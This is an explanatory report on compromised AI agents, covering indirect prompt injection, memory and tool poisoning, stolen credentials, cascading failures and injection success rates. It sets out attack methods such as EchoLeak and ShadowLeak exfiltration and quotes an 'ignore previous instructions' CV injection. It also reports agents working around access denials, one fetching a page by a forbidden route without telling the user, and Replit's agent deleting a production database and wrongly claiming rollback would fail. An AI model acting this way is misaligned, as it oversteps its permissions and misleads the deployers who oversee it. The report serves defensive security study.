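# Compromised AI agents and the downstream effects of their actions

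## What a compromised AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop. The model proposes a step towards a goal, the software carries it out with real tools, and the result returns to the model as text. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and arrange meetings, often with no person checking each step. The work requires passwords, keys and permissions, which work equally well if the agent uses them for the wrong purpose.

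A compromised agent is one that no longer follows the instructions of its deployer, the organisation using it (as distinct from the developer of the underlying model). An outsider may have taken control of it, or it may have gone wrong without outside interference. The consequences of its actions, called downstream effects, can reach well beyond the agent itself.

### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as software that runs in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts on its environment with the available tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The framework does not count a system without this loop as an agent, because the loop lets the software notice that one approach has failed and try another. Chess engines and self-driving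 cars also run loops of this sort, but language-model agents are more general. An organisation can use the same agent to work on invoices and on a codebase.

When Reid and colleagues use words like "plan", they mean only that the system produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. "Misbehave" likewise describes what the software did, without implying a motive.

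The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. It picks a request out of the model's output (look up this invoice, send this message), carries it out, and feeds the result back as input for the next round. It can also hold a request until a person approves it. Tools are the functions the agent can use through the harness, such as a search engine, a database, a mail account or a payment system. Memory stores notes from earlier steps or sessions and adds them to the model's input later. Credentials are the secret keys and tokens that identify the agent to other services. An agent's authority is everything its credentials and permissions allow it to do, whether or not the current task requires it.

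The model receives all of its input as one body of text, including the deployer's instructions, strangers' emails, web pages and tool outputs. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but models don't always do so.

Agents can also work in groups. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents, which it may create itself. More generally, a multi-agent system is any arrangement in which agents can affect what other agents do or know, whether by sending messages or by reading and writing the same files. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom connected their agents on purpose. The main exception was coding software that starts several worker agents in parallel. But agents belonging to different employees could interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or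 codebase.

### Why a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

Suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier falsely claims that the supplier's bank account has changed and gives a new number to use. An employee pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary, which repeats the false number. The chatbot has only produced text, which does no harm until somebody believes it.

If the same email goes to an agent with access to the supplier register and the payment system, the agent reads the message in one round of the loop, updates the register in the next, and pays the invoice in the one after that. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second, the mistake leads to a transfer of money because the harness and the credentials let the model act on it.

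*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts loosely worded requests to clear out old items and summarise the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them and sends the summary, with the affected data, to an outside address. It has permission to make every call involved.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same boundary. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers only systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

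### Hijacked and misbehaving agents

A hijacked agent is a compromised agent that an attacker steers. The attacker can do this without breaking into anything, by hiding instructions in content that the agent will later read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an employee who has clicked on nothing suspicious asks an AI office assistant to summarise an email thread that contains such instructions. The assistant instead collects earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the organisation.

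A misbehaving agent has no attacker behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates force reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent disables the updates. This meets its target but leaves the machine exposed. Sotiropoulos recounts a real incident on the coding platform Replit in which an agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

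Security specialists often use "compromised" only for hijacked agents. NIST separates attacks on models from the risk that "uncompromised models" may still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system, and the uptime agent would fall in the second category. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) further distinguishes full compromise of an agent from "goal hijacking", in which hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal. By that definition, even the assistant that leaked the emails might not count as compromised.

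There are good reasons for the narrow usage, because an attacker has aims and adapts when one route closes, and preventing attacks takes different work from preventing an agent from gaming its target. But the narrow usage fits poorly when the question is what happens after the deployer has lost control. An attacker who wanted unpatched servers would have the uptime agent issue the same command, with the same credential, to the same machines, and whatever depends on those machines would be equally at risk. With or without an attacker, an agent's authority determines what it can reach, and its connections determine where harm can spread. Investigators may not be able to tell the two cases apart at first, since the logs in both can show a trusted agent performing a permitted action.

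The wide sense has an unclear boundary. An agent may act sensibly on a false reading from another system. It has broken no rule and nobody is steering it, but its actions no longer serve its deployer. It seems right to include this agent because its errors spread in the same ways as those of other compromised agents, though "misbehaving" is a harsh word for it.

### Three kinds of downstream effect

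A compromised agent most directly affects the systems it acts on. It can delete files, change records, move money or disclose data. Some of these effects can be reversed, such as when an administrator restores a database from a sound backup. Disclosure cannot be reversed, because the recipient already knows the information.

A compromised agent can also affect the agents and people who rely on its output, and a false report is enough to do so. Sotiropoulos gives a hypothetical case from network defence in which a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents trust the alert, and their automated procedures begin isolating networks and shutting down services. In another of his examples, a finance employee approves a fraudulent transfer because an assistant reported that the supplier payment had passed its policy checks.

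A compromised agent can also affect other organisations, and these effects differ from internal ones mainly in who can do anything about them. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls a connection between two of its own agents. A contract or a platform's terms may govern a connection between two organisations, but a connection to an unknown agent on the open web may have no agreed rules. A deployer can switch off its own agent, but it cannot inspect a customer's systems or reverse what a supplier has already done in response to a false message.

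A single action can have all three effects. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents trust. An attacker who gains control of a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments. If the attacker alters one contract, the deployer's files contain a false record, every agent that consults it works from false information, and the deployer may end up in a dispute with the vendor.

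### The confused deputy

The oldest idea in this field comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which predates AI agents by decades. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

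A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler used its own permission to access a file that the user running it had no right to touch. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, one from the user and one from its own permission to write in the system directory. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

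Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the program a capability for that file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot direct output there.

The confused deputy problem also arises when agents take instructions in natural language. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Microsoft's red team describes a similar pattern between agents, where one agent falsely claims a role or permission and another acts on the claim. It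 notes that the confusion now comes about through natural language instead of system calls. That makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, so they could give each the proper authority, but an agent receives its several purposes mixed together in ordinary sentences.

In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, which lets more people confuse the deputy. The person at Tymshare had to be a user of the system, but a stranger can confuse an agent that reads email or browses the web by writing something the agent will come across. Not every compromised agent is a confused deputy, however. The uptime agent misused its authority when it disabled its updates, but nobody induced it to do so.

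### The OWASP list and cascading failures

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the ten main risks in agent systems. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it (OWASP, 2025).

| Code | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change an agent's goals through the text it takes in |
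| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent puts legitimate tools to harmful use |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials give an agent more authority than it should have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake outside components alter an agent's behaviour |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads an agent to write or run unsafe code |
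| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted falsehoods steer an agent in later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust an agent's output too much |
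| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Misaligned or compromised agents depart from their intended purpose |

Most of the other entries name a way for a fault to start, whereas ASI08 covers what happens afterward. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the software-security company Snyk, puts a poisoned memory or a forged message that affects a single agent under its own heading, and applies ASI08 when the fault spreads to other agents, sessions or domains.

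Snyk's worked example involves no attacker. Four agents manage a company's cloud servers. After a software update, a cost-reporting service returns figures in the wrong unit, so servers running at 30 to 80 per cent of capacity appear to be running at 3 to 8 per cent. The planning agent concludes that the company is paying for idle machines, saves that conclusion in its memory and proposes cuts. An approval rule for low-risk savings lets the plan through without human review. The deployment agent removes the capacity, and the security agent finds no breach of policy. The failing services stop sending alerts, so the monitoring agent sees fewer of them and reports success. Hours later, applications that customers use begin to time out. Restoring the servers would not fix the underlying problem, because the planning agent's memory still records the cuts as a success and it would propose them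 again.

The wrong unit is the originating fault, and ASI08, the category for cascading failures, covers everything after it. However, both this example and the false alarm in Sotiropoulos's network-defence case are invented. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the risks on the list are not theoretical, and they name a real incident for six of the ten categories, but not for cascading failures. The case for including cascading failures in December 2025 rested more on reasoning about how agents connect, and on the long record of such failures in ordinary distributed computing, than on any named cascade among AI agents.

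## How an organisation loses control of its agent

A cascade starts when one agent goes wrong, which can happen in five main ways. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, plant falsehoods in its memory, supply it with a malicious tool or steal its credentials. The agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. Each route alters a different part of the system, so the loss of control lasts longer for some than for others.

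### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection reaches the model inside ordinary content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so.

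The planted instruction changes the text for the current task but not the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The harness normally sends the task's text back to the model at every round, so the instruction can influence each later step until the task ends. A new session is unaffected unless the agent reads the same content again.

Text that an attacker injects into a public web page stays there, so a single injection can compromise any agent that processes the page. The attacker doesn't need to know whose agents those are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety testing report published with the model).

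### Why models follow instructions found in data

The NCSC article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A website may insert the name a visitor enters directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may then get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine cannot treat that text as an instruction.

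A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Both reach it as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C objects that marking some passages as data, or training the model to rank the deployer's instructions first, imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't have. These methods make the model less likely to obey a stranger, but they can't rule it out. He thinks even less of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

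He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He borrows Hardy's idea and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Better permission handling could repair Tymshare's compiler, but on this view nobody can fully repair the model, so designers should assume that some injections will succeed.

### How often injections succeed

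Developers now publish measurements of how often hijacking attacks succeed. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST reported tests in which newly devised attacks succeeded far more often than known ones, and repeating an attack raised its success rate further. The models tested are long out of date, but both effects still matter when reading newer figures.

Some current tests use a fixed set of attacks, which the security firm Gray Swan collects from competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. For the set that Anthropic used, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how a model responds. The table draws on Anthropic's card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and an independent study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute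 of Technology, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Fixed set | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Fixed set | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
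| Claude Opus 5, coding | Adapted to earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | Adaptive | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks, safeguards on | Larger fixed set | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
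| Small models hardened by the researchers, everyday tasks | Ready-made attacks | Average per attempt | Under 0.5% | Help Net Security |
| Small models hardened by the researchers, hard tasks | Adaptive | About 250 | Up to 10% of 40 tasks | Help Net Security |

The Claude figures in the table are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards. Anthropic's products add probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, probes cut the share of successful attempts to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a success to 4.

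Astra and Opus 5 can't be reliably ranked on these numbers, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model included in both reports, within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Anthropic's set and 27.0% of the time on OpenAI's. Comparisons within one report are safer, and they show large improvements. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, failed on 7.03% of attempts in the coding test and 31.5% in the browser test. On OpenAI's set, the rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

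OpenAI also measures indirect injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's failure rate as 3.77%, and OpenAI's figures for Astra imply 0.21%. OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of attacker.

Newer or more capable models are not always harder to hijack. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent in real use will be breached, because the testers choose difficult scenarios, make sure that the model sees the attack and allow far more attempts than most real attackers could make unnoticed. But a real attacker may think of a better attack than any in the test.

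### What repetition does

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that an attacker makes *n* independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A success rate that looks negligible per attempt can therefore be too high for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

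Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

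In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes fell in one. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average describes none of them. For a given average, uneven odds across scenarios always lower the expected share that an attacker breaks, because repeat successes in the same scenario don't increase that share.

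Attack tools also reuse the same tricks. In the study that Help Net Security describes, the researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions on unseen attacks. Attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, against 11 for the other. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. If they are right, a thousand failed attacks may include only a few dozen distinct ones, so they are poor evidence that a new kind of attack will fail.

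The attempts also aren't independent, because a failure can affect later attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so *p* rises as the attempts go on, but failures can also alert the deployer, who may cut the attacker off.

Agents that run the same model also tend to fail together. If 1,000 organisations' agents read one malicious page and each has a 0.1% chance of falling for it, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent falls for it. If the agents all respond identically, there is a 99.9% chance that none does and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The formula for a single agent gives the same result in both cases, even though the first means scattered small breaches and the second means a rare but very large one.

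### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's browser test, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier, a separate program that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

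At ten attempts per scenario, the test made 1,290 attempts, and all of them failed. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.23% would produce that result about one time in twenty, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Since successes cluster, the test's coverage is probably better measured by its 129 scenarios, which is a small sample.

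A zero attack success rate against one set of attacks in one setting also guarantees little about other attacks or settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In Anthropic's July coding test, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 scenarios when extended thinking was off. The models and the tests differ, so these results don't show that one model got worse.

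A better objection to the NCSC's pessimism is that a system can keep data and instructions apart even if the model inside it can't. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a design called CaMeL that converts the user's request into restricted code. An interpreter outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use, so the protection does not depend on a model recognising an attack. But David C also recommends safeguards of this sort, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. He denies that anyone can build a reliable boundary inside the model, and falling attack success rates do not contradict that.

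Defences can also fail by stopping useful work. Under one attack in the university study, the detection tool PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method. It did this by discarding every document it flagged, including data the task needed, so the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. The evidence so far supports the claim that defences greatly reduce the risk for some models in some settings, but not that they eliminate it.

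### Poisoned memory

An attacker can also try to plant a falsehood or an instruction in the notes an agent keeps in memory. For example, an agent that reads the earlier email with the false bank account number might save that number as the supplier's current details. The agent would then still pay the wrong account next month, even if the deployer deleted the email and started a new session.

As in an ordinary injection, the model's weights don't change, but the agent's stored notes do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely, even after the original source is gone. An attacker can also change the memory gradually, so that no single entry looks alarming. The organisation regains control only when somebody finds and removes the bad entries and any later notes the agent derived from them. Memory can also preserve injections that copy themselves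 between agents.

The success rate of such attacks is much less clear than that of ordinary injection. The Forum notes that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks, and it gives no rate for these attacks.

### Malicious and altered tools

A tool can compromise an agent in two ways. Its code can do something other than what the agent requested, which can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly. The tool can also influence the model through text in its description or in the results it returns. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

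Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. Among the flagged skills, the figures were 26% and zero. A security check for malicious code alone would miss attacks written in plain sentences. These percentages cover only components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't measure how common bad tools are overall.

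The compromise lasts as long as the agent stays connected to the tool, even across new sessions. Approving the tool once does not help either. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where a deployer cannot verify the code. Watching for suspicious changes has limits, since 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox observed, leaving no clean version for comparison. Poisoned software packages can reach agents in a similar way.

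### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals an agent's key can send requests in the agent's name without influencing the model, and the agent may carry on working as usual. The attacker has hijacked the agent's identity rather than the agent itself, but a payment system that receives the requests can't distinguish them from the agent's own. The Australian Signals Directorate says that theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

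The attacker keeps this access until the key expires or someone revokes it. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes the vendor Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Of these agents, 19% had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expire. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days. Some of those may run only once a quarter, but 44% had been idle for 180 days. Arrakis's chief executive blames a lack of ownership, since an agent keeps its access when nobody is responsible for the agent.

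An outsider may be able to use an agent's access without stealing a key. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unsigned webhook, which is an outside request whose sender the agent cannot verify. Once running, the agent uses the credentials it already holds.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its scope when it meets an obstacle during a legitimate task. Agents are useful in large part because they try another approach after a failure. It is sensible for an agent to switch search tools when one has crashed, but it should stop or ask when an administrator has denied it access to a folder. Both obstacles reach the model as a line of text from a tool, and an agent that treats the denial as a malfunction will look for a way around it.

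OpenAI used simulated workplaces to test whether agents try to get around barriers such as access-denied errors. Each run began just after the agent had met a barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the agents. The figures also don't measure how often agents meet such barriers.

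An agent may be less likely to work around a block if it is told not to attempt anything similar than if it only receives an error message. In a related test, a second model blocked a command and gave the agent that instruction. Sol tried to get around the block in only 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose.

This route leaves the deployer with nothing to remove, because the tendency is in the model's weights. The episode may end with the task, but the behaviour can reappear when the model meets a similar obstacle, until the developer retrains the model or the deployer puts a firmer barrier in the way. According to Help Net Security, one of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 recorded that the exploit was outside its scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

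Ordinary use produces milder cases. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Opus 5 outputs it monitored internally. In one of them, the agent could not open a web page with its approved tools. Its instructions prohibited fetching the page any other way and required it to inform the user instead. In its recorded reasoning, the agent called the restriction absurd and settled on a narrower reading of the rule. It then fetched the page by the prohibited method and did not tell the user.

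## How a wrong decision becomes an authorised action

An agent that has decided to follow a stranger's instruction or take a forbidden shortcut has so far only produced text. To do damage, it must make a tool call, and the system that receives the call usually checks permissions first. Often this check works as designed but doesn't prevent the damage.

### From altered text to log entry

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a harmful action through a company's invoices. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One of the emails contains an attacker's text. With a log entry added at the end, the path has six stages:

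1. Context: the orchestrator reads the email, and the attacker's request for a payment joins the user's request in the model's input.
2. Plan: the model's next steps now include a payment as well as a summary.
3. Tool call: the orchestrator hands the payment to a finance sub-agent without passing on the restriction to reading, and the sub-agent calls the payment tool.
4. Permission check: the payment service receives a valid credential and confirms that its holder may make payments.
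5. Effect: the money moves.
6. Log entry: the service records that the finance sub-agent made a payment, with the time and the amount.

From the fourth stage on, the service cannot distinguish this payment from a legitimate one. It can identify the caller, but it has no access to the email, and the call doesn't show that the user only asked for a summary. A single agent with access to both the inbox and the payment tool would not need the handover, but the result would be the same. If the agent misbehaves on its own, the trigger is an obstacle such as an error message instead of the attacker's text, and the later stages are the same.

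### What the permission check tests

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority one party passes to another. A service can enforce both, but neither shows why an agent made a particular call.

Software can determine with certainty whether a payment is under the limit or goes to an approved supplier. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can only estimate whether the user wanted the payment, because that depends on the user's state of mind. The paper criticises Mastercard and Google for naming a standard "Verifiable Intent", which implies that intent can be checked with the same certainty as a payment limit. It also claims that nobody can definitively confirm intent even after the action. That seems too strong for the worst cases,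 since an owner whose database has been deleted can say with confidence that he never asked for this, although the check takes place before anyone has asked him.

Looking more closely at the call itself doesn't solve this. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats attacker-influenced text as sufficient reason for an action. An email address can be valid and appear in the document the agent is working on, but still belong to someone who should not receive the file. An instruction that sounds like routine auditing or debugging can require authority unrelated to the task.

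Hardy's confused deputy can be stated precisely, and the exact statement matters here. Let Priv(*X*) be the set of things that *X* may do, each written as a pair (*o*, *r*) of an object and a right, such as a file and permission to write to it. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a user *U* confuses a deputy *D* when

(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*),

and *U* sends *D* a request that causes *D* to exercise the right. At Tymshare, *o* was the billing file and *r* was the right to write to it.

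*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar definition for agents, but requires *U* to be the authenticated user who started the task. In its example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries from an agent that can. This case is straightforward to fix by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

The same fix may not help with the invoices. If the user who asked for the summary is a finance manager, her own permissions also allow payments, so both checks pass. The sender of the email is the one who lacks permission, but the system never checks his permissions because it treats his message as data. Only the broader definition can count him as *U*.

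### The procurement agent

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a procurement agent that an attacker hijacks through a low-risk tool. The organisation had given the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts for convenience, and it evaluated those permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Whoever compromises the tool can therefore do everything the agent is permitted to do.

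A minor tool, such as one that looks up delivery dates, can cause an agent to open contract files that the tool itself cannot access. The tool only has to return text that the model acts on, and the agent then opens the files with its own credentials. Before rating a tool as low-risk, an organisation needs to consider what the agent reading its output can access, as well as what the tool itself can access.

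The attacker uses carefully crafted requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs show a trusted agent doing routine work, which delays detection. The guidance adds that detection models tuned to normal behaviour tend to miss an intruder who acts under a trusted agent's identity. An auditor could read every entry and find nothing wrong unless they compared the altered contract with what the vendor had agreed to.

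### What makes the first harm larger

The most obvious factor is an agent having more authority than its task requires. The guidance mentions a calendar bot that can see every meeting in the organisation when it needs to see only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The blast radius of a compromised agent is the set of systems, data and people it can affect. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out that excess authority makes the blast radius of a compromised sub-agent extend beyond its task. Narrower credentials can reduce the blast radius.

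Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attack needs all three because the attacker instructs the agent through the untrusted content, and the agent then reads the private data and sends it out. A reviewer who assesses permissions one at a time could reasonably approve each of them.

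Willison's combination applies to stealing data. An attacker can destroy records or divert a payment without the outward channel, by planting text where an agent with permission to delete or pay will read it. An agent that misbehaves without an attacker needs only that permission to do the same damage.

Checking permissions only at start-up is another weakness. In another scenario in the guidance, an organisation gives a customer-support agent a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at the start. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions and calls account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. Reid and colleagues add that when somebody withdraws a permission during a long task, the change must interrupt agents already at work.

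Repeating a check helps only if something has changed since the last one or if the check examines the particular request. The procurement agent had broad access throughout, so checking before every payment whether it was allowed to make payments would have given the same result each time.

The guidance warns that agent systems can act faster than people can monitor them, so harmful behaviour may go unnoticed. Speed matters most when the service carries out a destructive command immediately, because by the time a person sees the alert, they can only try to repair the damage.

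### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security developed a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

The attacker has no account at the target organisation and sends an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The instructions lead it to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer automatically requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. To make this work, the researchers had to get past a filter for injected instructions,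 a filter for outside links and a restriction on where images could come from.

All three of Willison's capabilities were present, but nobody had deliberately granted the outward channel. Copilot could not send emails by itself. The channel came from how its answers were displayed, so a list of Copilot's tools would not have shown it. Copilot also had no need to exceed its read permissions, which were limited to what the employee could open.

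Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". The product was real, but the known attack was a controlled demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no known exploitation against customers. This doesn't prove that nobody exploited it, particularly since a victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both scores measure what the flaw would allow rather than the harm it actually caused.

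The same paper describes a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents embedded in it. The request came from the service's own computers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring of its machines. The deployer may then have no log entry to examine, not even a misleading one. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. This demonstration, too, was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

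### Two deleted databases

Misbehaving agents, by contrast, have already destroyed live data. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the tool, Fortune (2025) reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had placed the project under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent was doing development work but had permission to delete production data, and the database accepted its command. The freeze was therefore only an instruction to the agent, and no technical control enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

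The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried it and got the data back. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had been wrong. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

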